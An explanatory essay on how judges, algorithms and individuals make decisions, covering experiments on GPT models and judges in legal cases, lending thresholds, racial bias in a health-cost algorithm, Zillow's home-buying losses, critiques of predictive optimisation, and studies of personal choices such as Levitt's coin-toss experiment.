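A series of experiments compared how far judges follow the law with how far they respond to the person. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one. Separately, the researchers varied whether the precedent supported the lower court's decision. The precedent was weak, and the defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal.

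Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the lower court differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, report that 31 judges and 91 students from elite law schools took the same test. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

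Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Like the students, it was strongly influenced by precedent and unaffected by sympathy. They tried to make it more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, or by telling it to take sympathy into account. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. The article, which an AI model drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, concludes that this formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture". That goes too far, because they changed only the instructions, and training a model on different examples might have changed its behaviour.

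Posner gave a more convincing explanation in a lecture in April 2026. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he says that models learn from the "official story" of law, meaning the reasoning judges publish. If judges are moved by sympathy but leave it out of their opinions, as they did in the war crimes experiment, a model trained on those opinions will learn to leave it out too.

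### Do the results hold up?

The contrast between a rule-following machine and judges who respond to the person depends heavily on those 31 judges. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries on an international criminal appeal. Precedent again had barely any effect, and probably less than the defendant's irrelevant characteristics. But Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 American federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy, and at best weak evidence that the law made a difference.

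In their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran tested the newer model GPT-5 on the car accident case, in which the judge has to decide which state's law applies. As *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains, a Wyoming court follows a fixed rule and uses the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies a looser standard and uses the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived.

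Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but not every language model follows rules this strictly. Among older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79% and GPT-4.1 50%.

| Who decided | Case | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
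|---|---|---|---|
| 31 US federal judges | War crimes appeal | None detected | Strong |
| 91 US law students | War crimes appeal | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | War crimes appeal | Strong | None detected |
| 61 US federal judges | Car accident | Correct in 52% of cases | None detected |
| GPT-5 | Car accident | Correct in 100% of cases | None detected |

Posner and Saran warn against concluding that the judges were careless. A legal standard leaves room for discretion, and apparent inconsistency may be a deliberate effort to avoid an unjust result. But if the judges were bending the law out of concern for the people involved, we would expect them to have favoured the sympathetic party, and they didn't. They may have had some other idea of justice. The simpler explanation is that the inconsistency is noise, and that the question was hard to answer in 50 minutes.

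### Error or mercy?

In the war crimes case, the judges did lean towards one defendant, and researchers disagree about whether this was a fault. Spamann and Klöhn treat the judges' sympathy as bias. Posner and Saran, quoted by Norton and Rapoport, say that this apparent weakness "is actually a strength", because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome.

Posner and Saran's main evidence is that GPT-4o decided like the students. They argue that the model must be the worse judge unless students make better judges than professionals do. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because professionals can be better judges overall and still be worse at setting aside a defendant's character. Grove and colleagues found that experience did not help clinicians outperform formulas. But those clinicians were making forecasts, which researchers could check against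 what happened later. No later event shows whether an appeal should have succeeded, so the argument has to be about the purpose of the decision.

When a bank estimates whether the baker will repay, it wants an accurate forecast. An officer who raises her score because he likes her makes an error, unless his liking reflects something real about her reliability. The bank may still lend to her out of kindness, but it should know that it is taking a greater risk. Marking an exam is similar, since a mark is meant to compare students on the same scale. In University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Posner treats the greater consistency of AI grading as a point in favour of its fairness.

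An appeal on a point of law also settles what the law means for other people. If a judge reads the law generously because this defendant is likeable, the next defendant may get a different reading just because he is less likeable. Norton describes a stricter practice, in which her feelings can affect what she writes about a rule but not who wins. If the law requires a result she dislikes, she says she will "hold my nose and do it", perhaps adding a footnote that urges the higher court to reconsider.

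Some cases can't be settled by applying a rule more carefully. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper arguing that judgement can't be reduced to computation when the values underlying the law are contested. Alston and Lehr name three situations in which this happens. The facts may be of a kind the law never anticipated, the legal standard may not settle whether the facts meet it, or the judge may have to weigh things that have no common measure. A model's perfect score on a question with a known answer is weak evidence of how well it would judge such cases. Sympathy doesn't necessarily give the right answer either. A judge still has to explain why this defendant's situation should count, and why it would count for anyone else in it.

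The judges in the war crimes experiment gave no such explanation, which is the best reason to doubt that they were showing mercy. When a judge writes that a defendant's remorse justifies leniency, a higher court can review that reason and check whether other remorseful defendants received the same leniency, but it can't review sympathy that the judge never mentions. Language models don't solve this problem because, as Posner points out, the reasons they give may not be what produced their decisions.

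The options open to the judge also matter. In the war crimes appeal, a judge who felt for the defendant could only uphold or reverse the lower court's decision. A judge setting a sentence can take six months off it because of the defendant's circumstances, without changing the law on guilt.

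## What is lost when a case is reduced to yes or no?

Many decision algorithms can give only a yes or a no, unlike a judge setting a sentence. To build such an algorithm, someone has to choose an aim, pick a measurable outcome to stand for it, estimate how likely that outcome is in each case and set a threshold. The answer rarely shows which of these choices produced it.

### Where the threshold comes from

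Suppose a plumber wants to borrow $2,000 to repair his van. The lender will earn $200 if he repays and lose $1,800 if he defaults. If p is the chance of default, g the gain from a good loan and l the loss from a bad one, the lender's average profit is

(1 − p) × g − p × l

A lender can expect to profit from a loan when the chance of default is below g/(g + l), where g is its gain if the borrower repays and l is its loss if the borrower defaults. With a gain of $200 and a loss of $1,800, the limit is 200/2,000, or 10%. The lender turns down a plumber whose score implies a 12% chance of default, because a loan to him would lose $40 on average.

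That calculation leaves out the effects on the plumber. Suppose a working van would be worth $600 to him after he has paid for the loan, while a default would do him $2,000 of harm, mostly by ruining his credit record. Lender and plumber together would then gain $800 from a good loan and lose $3,800 from a bad one. The limit rises to 800/4,600, or 17.4%, so a lender that counted both sides would approve the loan. On average, the lender would still lose $40, but the plumber would gain $288.

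Both lenders use the same forecast. They disagree about whose gains and losses should count, and more data wouldn't settle that. A lender that counts the borrower's interests can still reject some applicants who would benefit. For example, an applicant with a 20% chance of default would gain $80 on average, but the lender would lose $200.

A commercial lender has little reason to give up $40 so that a stranger can gain $288. A government that wanted these loans made could pay the lender slightly more than $40 for each one. But it would first have to know that such loans exist, and a refusal alone doesn't show that the loan would have done more good than harm.

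The formula also assumes that about 12 in every 100 applicants like the plumber actually default. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such an assumption failing. Some American courts use a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build it. A threshold chosen for that data keeps too many people in jail in those places.

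Lenders can't easily check their own thresholds, because they can count the customers who default but never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. Wang and colleagues note that Upstart's lending model has the same gap, since it has default records only for people who received a loan.

### Near misses and missing options

An applicant with a 10.1% chance of default gets the same refusal as one with a 40% chance. Lending to the first would cost the lender $2 on average, and lending to the second $600. The first applicant misses a loan worth about $337 to her. Someone at 9.9% gets the full loan, although the lender expects to make only $4 more from her than from the applicant at 10.1%. No scorecard is precise enough to tell these two people apart. A lender that considers the estimated chance of default as well as the yes-or-no result can treat applicants who narrowly miss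 the cutoff differently, for instance by passing their cases to a person.

The lender can also look for a third option. The plumber might manage with $1,000 for the most urgent repairs. The lender would then gain $100 or lose $900, so the threshold is still 10%, but smaller repayments are easier to keep up. If they lower his chance of default to 7%, the lender makes $30 on average, which is better than refusing him and much better than lending him the full amount.

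Alternatively, the lender could charge more. At a 12% chance of default, it breaks even if each repaid loan earns about $245. But a more expensive loan is also harder to repay. If the extra $45 raises the plumber's chance of default to 13%, the lender loses money again, about $21 on average. Wang and colleagues point out that standard predictive models leave out this effect of the decision on the outcome.

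Asking for more facts may be better still. Suppose half of the applicants with the plumber's score have a 4% chance of default and half have a 20% chance, and a $10 check of their bank statements would show which is which. The lender would then lend only to the safer half and make $120 on each loan, which comes to $60 per applicant, or $50 after the check. The check is less useful for an applicant with a 40% chance of default, because only very strong evidence would bring the estimate below 10%.

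A pretrial algorithm estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and a judge then decides whether to hold or release him. That choice leaves out options that can be cheaper than either, such as helping him get to court. Wang and colleagues cite research by Fishbane and co-authors, who found that reminding defendants of their appointments reduced missed dates. A defendant who can't get time off work may need a different hearing time, but his score won't show this because the algorithm doesn't identify why he might stay away.

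The reason for a high score matters even more in child protection. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a screening tool to help decide which families to investigate. A family might score high because of abuse or poverty, and Wang and colleagues note that the tool can't distinguish the two. Money or housing could help a poor family, but an investigation might only frighten it.

### Aims without an exchange rate

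Adding the plumber's gains to the lender's assumed that a dollar matters equally to both. Even without that assumption, the loan is worth making as long as a dollar for the plumber counts for more than about 14 cents for the lender. Other aims are harder to measure on a single scale.

When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American officials prioritized broad groups, with healthcare workers near the front, though they could have ranked everyone by risk of death. Wang and colleagues explain that these workers faced a high risk and that people also felt they deserved early protection for their bravery. To include that bravery in a score, someone would have to decide how many percentage points of risk a year's work on a COVID ward should equal.

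Ranking people by group still involved a trade-off, since putting nurses first made other people wait. But officials could explain the order, and the public could understand and dispute it. Officials could also treat bravery as a reason to put one group ahead of another, without having to give it the same weight against other factors for every individual.

### Medical costs in place of medical need

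A lender can measure repayment, which is close to what it cares about. Hospitals have a harder task when they choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm that helps with this choice in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Its manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, as a proxy for need.

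The records covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration by the programme, while doctors received a prompt to consider the rest of the top 45%.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the threshold for the top 3% of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm didn't use race. The gap arose because, among patients with the same number of conditions, black patients had $1,801 less in costs each year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer access to care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination may all have contributed.

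A better forecast would not have fixed the problem. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a specialist every month and the other can't get time off work to go. A perfect prediction of costs would still rank the second person lower.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome to predict. When they used total costs, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were black. When they used active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. The top 3% by predicted costs accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of active chronic conditions, while the top 3% by predicted conditions accounted for 12.1% of costs and 14.8% of conditions. Which outcome is better to predict depends on whether the programme is meant to find patients with high costs or patients who are ill.

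Doctors did little to correct the proxy, even though they could enrol patients whom the algorithm had not placed in the top group. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Random selection among people with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the hospital had instead chosen the patients predicted to be sickest in each score group, the figure would have been 26.9%.

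The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. On one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company tried an index that combined health and costs, which cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer says that developers should audit such tools before using them on patients, but that medicine still needs AI because people can't handle so many variables alone.

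It is less clear how far the improvement reached patients. In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified the product as Optum's ImpactPro and listed healthcare costs as its target. But they relied on the 2019 study, so their list doesn't show whether Optum had changed the product by 2023.

Even the improved index is a proxy for how much a patient would gain from the programme. It shows who is ill, and hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain most. But someone with four well-managed conditions may gain less than someone with one that is getting out of control.

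### When Zillow bought houses

Profit is easier to measure than health, but a company may have to commit money long before it knows the result. In 2018 the American property website Zillow began buying homes for cash, renovating them and reselling them. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. It lost about $304 million in the programme because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. The company decided to close the programme and cut a quarter of its staff. Zillow Group (2021) expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy.

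Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices. For homes costing $250,000 to $500,000, where Zillow seems to have bought most, annual growth in the number of sales did fall from 48% in May to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021). But rivals faced the same market, and Bisnow (2021) reports that Opendoor and Offerpad had started buying fewer homes that summer.

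Investors who sued Zillow offer another explanation. They allege, in claims summarised in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), that the company was falling behind its rivals and began a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up. Managers allegedly raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also allegedly cut what it paid contractors, who then turned down work, leaving the company with a backlog of unrenovated homes.

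On a $400,000 house, an extra 7% is $28,000, which could easily turn an expected profit into a loss. If the investors are right, the number of homes bought had become a proxy for success, and people overrode the algorithm to improve that number. The Ninth Circuit allowed the investors to sue as a group in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), and Zillow asked the Supreme Court to review that decision in its petition, *Zillow v. Jaeger* (2026). The lower courts ruled on whether the case could proceed as a group action and didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

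A buyer can also lose money even when its estimates are right on average. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000, and an algorithm offers $380,000 for one and $420,000 for the other. The first owner refuses and the second accepts, so the company overpays by $20,000 on the only house it buys. Any buyer whose offers contain errors faces this problem, because sellers are more likely to accept the offers that are too high. To detect it, the company would have to look separately at the houses whose owners accepted, because the errors average out across all houses.

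### Letting merchants overrule the software

Zillow's experience, as the investors describe it, is a warning about human intervention, but unsupervised automated pricing has also gone badly wrong. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an algorithm that tracked competitors and priced a textbook at $23 million. They also mention thousands of products priced at £0.01, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000.

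Two sensible pricing rules could together produce an absurd price that anyone who looked at the listing would recognize as a mistake. Suppose one seller's program always asks 1% less than its rival, and the rival's program always asks 25% more. Each round of changes raises the price by almost 24%, so after 60 rounds a $50 book costs more than $17 million.

Other errors are visible only to someone with private information. Software may recommend dropping a clutch from a shop's stock because nobody has bought one for a year, when the merchant knows that a nearby delivery firm has just bought 20 vans that use it. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) starts from this possibility and tests how letting merchants at a car spare parts retailer override a data-driven tool affected profits. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran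 two field experiments with a similar purpose at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms price most products and managers can change the prices.

A retailer's ordinary records can't show whether giving a merchant the power to override decisions pays overall. If the merchant keeps the clutch and sells three, the company sees those sales but not what it would have earned by stocking something else. The merchant may also remember the delivery vans and forget the parts he kept for no good reason. The retailer therefore needs an experiment that compares similar products or periods with and without the power to override.

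### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues argue that problems of this kind count against a whole class of systems, which they call predictive optimisation. These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. COMPAS belongs to this class because it learns from data on past defendants to predict whether a new one will reoffend, but the program Indiana used to check welfare claims does not, because it applied rules that people had written.

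Their seven objections include bad proxies, training data that doesn't match the people being judged, good predictions that lead to bad decisions, and the difficulty of predicting people's futures. They cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which a simple formula with two inputs was almost as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137.

Fairness creates a further difficulty that better engineering can't remove. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 defendants, 60% of those with high scores and 20% of those with low scores go on to reoffend. Group A has 50 people with high scores, and group B has 20. Among those who won't reoffend, 20 out of 60 in group A have a high score, compared with 8 out of 72 in group B. A high score indicates the same risk in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are three times as likely to get one in group A. The only way to equalise these error rates, short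 of perfect prediction, is to let the same score indicate different risks in different groups.

The remaining objections concern how people respond to the system. People affected by a decision need an explanation and a way to appeal, which take up some of the time automation saved. They may also change their behaviour to get a better score. One proposal for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Younger patients would have scored better, so people with failing kidneys would have had less reason to protect their remaining kidney function and delay a transplant.

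Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify predictive optimisation systems before anyone uses them. They called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate" in a 2023 draft. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they argue that it fails "on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

The evidence is suggestive but uneven. The researchers found 47 possible examples, chose eight important ones and reported at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each. For one of the eight, the life insurance tool Velogica, the evidence for all seven flaws is partial or circumstantial. Finding a flaw also doesn't show that a system is worse than what it replaced. The researchers accept that some uses are harmless, such as advertising holidays to people predicted to want one.

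Wang and colleagues use joint replacements to show why the size of the harm matters. Kleinberg and co-authors had argued that some policy problems need only a prediction, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain. They proposed identifying patients likely to die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, too soon to benefit much from it. Postponing surgery for the riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 futile operations but also delay it for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues object that almost 80% of these decisions would be wrong.

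That proportion alone doesn't show whether the policy does more good than harm. By the same reasoning as for the plumber's loan, it does if a futile operation is at least 3.7 times as bad as a needless postponement, even before counting the patients who would get the operations instead. Wang and colleagues have a better objection, that patients differ in how high a risk of death they would accept for a chance to walk without pain. Under a single threshold, they can't make that choice for themselves.

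### Human rules are crude too

The main reply is that people were using crude thresholds long before machine learning. Wang and colleagues discuss a 2022 paper by Johnson and Zhang, who compared predictive scores with the rules welfare offices commonly use. To write these rules, officials start with a vague idea of who deserves help, choose facts that seem relevant and turn them into categories. They seldom test whether the rule works, and an organised group may get its members added to the list of people who qualify.

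For example, an office might help any family of three or more with an income below $25,000. A family of three on $24,900 qualifies, while another on $25,100 with a disabled child doesn't. A score could account for the child and treat the extra $200 as a small difference. Letting an official decide might also help the second family, but it would bring back the inconsistency of human judgement, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

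They answer that an office can test its rules and that well-designed formulas, simple enough to work out by hand, often match the accuracy of machine learning. This is a good reason to prefer a formula that people can understand. But most of their objections still apply, because a hand-made points table can also use the wrong proxy or leave out a useful third option.

A crude rule has the advantage that people can plan around it, which may not be true of a more precise prediction. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that drops its minimum driving age of 16 and instead gives licences to teenagers with a low predicted risk of accidents. Families could no longer plan, because nobody would know when a child would qualify. An age limit refuses some careful 15-year-olds, but they know when they will be old enough.

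When a resource is scarce and scores can't reliably separate the applicants, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery. A college could set a minimum standard and draw names from everyone who meets it. This would be fairer than pretending to know which of two near-identical applicants is better. But Wang and colleagues warn against using a lottery for decisions such as bail, where equal treatment matters more.

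### When a language model reads the file

A language model can read a business plan or a caseworker's notes in seconds, so the lender no longer has to leave out the baker's contract with the hotel. The effect on the decision depends on how the lender uses the model.

The lender could ask the model to pick out facts, such as a signed contract, and add them to the scorecard. The aim and threshold would stay the same, and a developer would still need to know how often past borrowers with similar contracts repaid. Or the lender could ask the model directly whether to make the loan. There may then be no stated chance of default and no threshold that anyone can examine, which makes it harder to see whose gains and losses counted.

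A model can also read a fact without giving it weight, as GPT-4o did with the sympathetic facts in the war crimes appeal. So a lender can't assume that the hotel contract influenced the answer just because the model mentions it. One way to check is to submit the same file with and without the contract and compare the results over many cases.

Free text is easy to tailor, too. Wang and colleagues note that job applicants already fill their CVs with keywords from the advertisement. Suppose the plumber writes that he has a contract with a letting agency. Suppose also that applicants who really have such a contract default 8% of the time, and that a loan to one of them would earn the lender $40 on average. If a third of the applicants who claim a contract are making it up, and these default 20% of the time, the average default rate is 12% again, so the letter doesn't help the lender unless someone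 checks the contract.

Some facts never reach the file, as when a jobseeker is too embarrassed to explain why she needs a course. Missing information can also disadvantage the same groups that a bad proxy does. In the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, black patients averaged more active illnesses than white patients (1.90 compared with 1.20) but fewer outpatient visits a year (4.31 compared with 4.94). A model that read every note from those visits would often have less information about the sicker patients.

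The Allegheny screening tool has the opposite problem, because families who rely on public services leave more records than those who pay for private help. If a model read the county's full case notes, it might find a mother's account of her depression if she had been treated at a public clinic, but it would find nothing about an equally depressed mother who saw a private therapist. The county could ask both families the same questions, but the second mother would have to be willing to answer them.

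## Can personal choices be optimised?

Someone deciding whether to leave a job, end a relationship or move to another city may not know how each option will turn out, how much weight to give its good and bad sides, or what she will care about afterwards. This makes the choice hard to optimise, even though she seems well placed to do it. She knows far more about her own life than any bank could collect and, unlike a lender that refuses the plumber a loan for a van, she has to live with the result.

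### Letting a coin decide

A coin toss is the simplest possible yes-or-no rule, and it ignores the details of the case. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) tested this rule on people who couldn't make up their minds. Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, opened a website in January 2013 where they could toss a virtual coin. He recruited mainly through the podcast and blog of Freakonomics, the popular economics series he co-writes. In about a year, the site had some 165,000 visitors and recorded 22,511 usable tosses. The most common serious question was whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), followed by whether to break up with a partner (1,686). Other people asked about diets, tattoos and beards.

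Heads here means the side of the coin that recommended a change. The website encouraged people who got heads to make the change within two months, and asked those who got tails to leave things alone for at least that long. Levitt surveyed everyone twice after the toss, and received 13,935 replies at two months and 8,159 at six months.

If people had ignored the coin, about half would have matched it by chance. Among those who replied, 56% had done what it recommended on important questions, and more than 67% had done so on less important ones after two months. Getting heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to make an important change. For quitting a job, the difference was 7 points at six months.

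People who made an important change were about one point happier after six months, on a ten-point scale, than people who didn't. This alone doesn't show that change made them happier, since someone with a better job lined up is more likely to quit. But chance decided who got heads, so Levitt could use the coin to estimate the effect:

effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

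For important decisions, Levitt estimated a gain of 2.15 points in happiness at six months among people whose choice depended on the coin. Since they made up about one in nine participants (0.112), this implies that people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier on average than people who got tails. The estimate assumes that this whole difference came from the people whose choice depended on the coin. Levitt found no clear effect at two months, and none at either date for less important decisions.

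If undecided people were judging their options correctly, those who got heads and those who got tails should have ended up equally happy. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes. In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a release from Oxford University Press, he suggests, as a rule of thumb, choosing the change whenever you can't decide.

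### How much can the coin tell us?

The estimate of 2.15 points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.4. For quitting a job, the estimate was 5.2 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 9.7. A gain of 5.2 would take a worker from 4 to above 9. The formula becomes unreliable when the coin barely affects behaviour, because it then divides by a number close to zero. After two months, heads had raised the share of people who moved home by only 0.4 percentage points, so the formula gave a benefit from moving of 56 points on a ten-point scale.

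The size of the scale is unclear, because the published version of *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes it as having seven points. A safer summary is that the estimated effect of an important change was about one standard deviation, which is still very large.

The formula also assumes that the coin affected happiness only by influencing whether people made a change. Levitt found that heads partly brought forward changes that people would have made later anyway. Someone who quit in the first month because of the coin, instead of in the fifth, counts as a quitter at six months either way. If the extra time since quitting made her happier, the formula wrongly attributes her gain to people who would otherwise have stayed.

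Another problem is that the study relies on what people say about themselves. Someone who has given up a secure job may not want to admit, even to herself, that she regrets it. About 30% of participants had named a friend or relative whom Levitt could also survey. When he simply compared people who made a change with people who didn't, friends reported much the same difference in happiness as the participants did. But too few friends replied to check the estimate that uses the coin. Their answers also showed that people who followed the coin were more likely to complete the survey, and Levitt calculates that this may account for a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions.

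The participants were mostly young, male and well educated, and all of them were willing to toss a coin over a serious choice. The study also did not measure the happiness of any partners they left.

Even if change helps on average, the nurse who can't decide whether to leave her ward needs to know whether it would help her. The estimated gain from an important change was 3.1 points for participants with incomes above $50,000 and 0.6 for those below. This may be because savings make it easier to leave a job, but the gap could also be due to chance. The estimate was almost exactly zero for returning to education, and slightly negative but very imprecise for having a child. Few of those who decided to have a child after tossing heads could have had the baby within six months.

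A rule tailored to each person would need far more data. At six months, 908 people had answered the survey about quitting a job, and the margin of error was about 4.5 points. To cut that to one point, Levitt would have needed nearly 19,000 replies, and more still to divide people by age, income or occupation. His results are a weak reason for the nurse to resign, though they do give her good reason to ask whether she is staying out of habit.

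### Is it worth looking for the best job?

She could search for the best option instead of choosing between two. The economist Herbert Simon called this maximising. He contrasted it with satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, as a lender does when it accepts any applicant who clears its threshold.

Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, followed students from 11 American colleges and universities as they looked for work during their final year. At the start, 548 students rated statements, including one about checking other radio stations even when fairly satisfied with what was playing. The researchers classed students who scored in the upper half as maximisers and the rest as satisficers.

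Maximisers found jobs with average starting salaries of $44,515, 20% more than the $37,085 for satisficers. But they rated their satisfaction with the job at 7.02 out of 9, compared with 7.58 for satisficers, and were less satisfied even when the researchers allowed for salary. They relied more on rankings, family and comparisons with their peers, daydreamed more about jobs they weren't pursuing, and more often wished they had looked at more options.

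Searching for the best option might make people feel worse about the result, but an anxious temperament could also explain much of the difference between maximisers and satisficers. The study did not randomly assign students to maximise or satisfice, and maximisers already felt worse in the first survey, when they were just starting to look. On a nine-point scale of negative feelings such as stress and worry, they averaged 5.54 then, against 4.81 for satisficers. By the last survey, both groups felt better and the gap had narrowed slightly, from 0.73 to 0.59. Maximisers' higher pay may also have other causes, although it remained after Iyengar and colleagues allowed for grades, subject and university rank.

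The students also rated jobs they had accepted but mostly had not yet started. A satisficer who was content in May might discover by December that her pay doesn't cover her rent. The figures can't show whether $7,430 a year is worth about half a point of satisfaction, since a student with large debts could reasonably answer differently from one with none.

A program that searched every vacancy might help a job seeker find a higher salary without the tiring search. It could also make things worse by showing her many more jobs she didn't get. If she wants the program to satisfice, she can set her minimum requirements and have it stop at the first job that meets them.

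### Can an algorithm predict attraction?

The job search had a salary to optimise, but dating services promise something more personal, a partner who suits the particular customer. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tested whether an algorithm could pick such pairs before they met.

Two groups of single American undergraduates took part, 163 people in 2005 and 187 in 2007. The students first answered a 30-minute questionnaire about their personality, values, well-being and what they wanted in a partner. One or two weeks later, each went on about 12 four-minute speed-dates with students of the opposite sex, and after each date rated their desire for the person on a nine-point scale.

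Joel and colleagues divided each rating into parts. Suppose the average rating is 5, Laura rates the men she meets one point above average, and the women rate Ben half a point above average. From this alone, we would expect Laura to give Ben 6.5. If she gives him 8, the extra 1.5 points are her particular desire for him. A service needs to predict this part to find a match for Laura rather than send every woman to the most popular man.

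The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The method can detect combinations of traits that nobody thought to look for, such as a liking for extraverts among people with low self-esteem. The models predicted 4 to 18% of the variation in how much people desired others in general, and 7 to 27% of the variation in how desirable others found them. They predicted none of the variation in particular desire, even though it was the largest part, about 35% of all variation in ratings.

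One explanation is that the relevant facts don't exist until two people meet. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Romantic Matches Are Hard to Predict Before People Meet*, a meeting creates a shared experience that nobody can predict. Laura may like Ben because of a joke that neither would have made to anyone else, and a longer questionnaire couldn't capture that.

But the failure may also reflect the study's limits. The models had only questionnaire answers, not photographs, voices or records of how people behaved. They learned from only about 1,000 dates in each group, with hundreds of possible predictors, so a larger study might find a weak pattern. The experiment also measured attraction between young students after four minutes, and a service might be better at predicting who will still get along after four years. Joel and colleagues doubt this, because the best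 predictors of how a relationship will go are features of the relationship itself, such as commitment and closeness, which don't exist until the couple meet.

If Laura doesn't want children, an algorithm could still save her time by filtering out men who do. It would be much less useful for predicting which of the remaining men she will fall for.

### What if neither option is better?

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices would stay hard even if we knew all the facts. In her view, two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par".

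Suppose the nurse is torn between staying on her ward and training as a furniture maker, and the hospital then offers her another $500 a year. If the two careers had been exactly equal in value, the raise would make staying the better choice. But she may reasonably be just as torn as before. Chang takes cases like this as evidence that the options were not equal in value.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Say the ward scores 8 for security and 4 for freedom, while furniture making scores 4 and 9. If w is the weight on security and 1 − w the weight on freedom, the totals are

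ward = 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

furniture = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

The ward comes out ahead when w is above 0.56, or above 0.53 if the raise lifts its security score to 8.5. If any weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is reasonable, some reasonable weights favour each career, both before and after the raise, even though the raise improves the ward's score at every weight. A program that uses a single weight will always produce a ranking, but only because whoever chose that weight has already settled the question that was troubling her.

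Philosophers who reject parity agree that the choice feels hard but explain the difficulty differently. Donald Regan argued that one option is always better unless the two are equal, and that we mistake our ignorance of the answer for the absence of one. In the model, this would mean that one weight is correct and the nurse doesn't know it. John Broome treats the problem as vagueness. On his account, "better" may have no sharp boundary in such cases, much as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

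Levitt's experiment gives some support to the explanation from ignorance. His participants couldn't decide, yet those who got heads on an important question were happier later. So at least some of them had failed to recognise which option would make them happier. This shows that feeling torn is poor evidence that two options are on a par, but it doesn't refute Chang, because happiness after six months is only one of the things that make a career or a marriage worth choosing.

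The dispute affects what the nurse should do next. If she doesn't know enough to compare the careers, she should look for more facts, perhaps by spending a week in a workshop. If the careers are on a par, more facts won't help. Chang proposes that she can then commit to one of them. By committing to furniture making, she gives herself a reason to pursue it that she didn't have before. Tossing a coin would also end the indecision, but she would have picked a career without committing to it.

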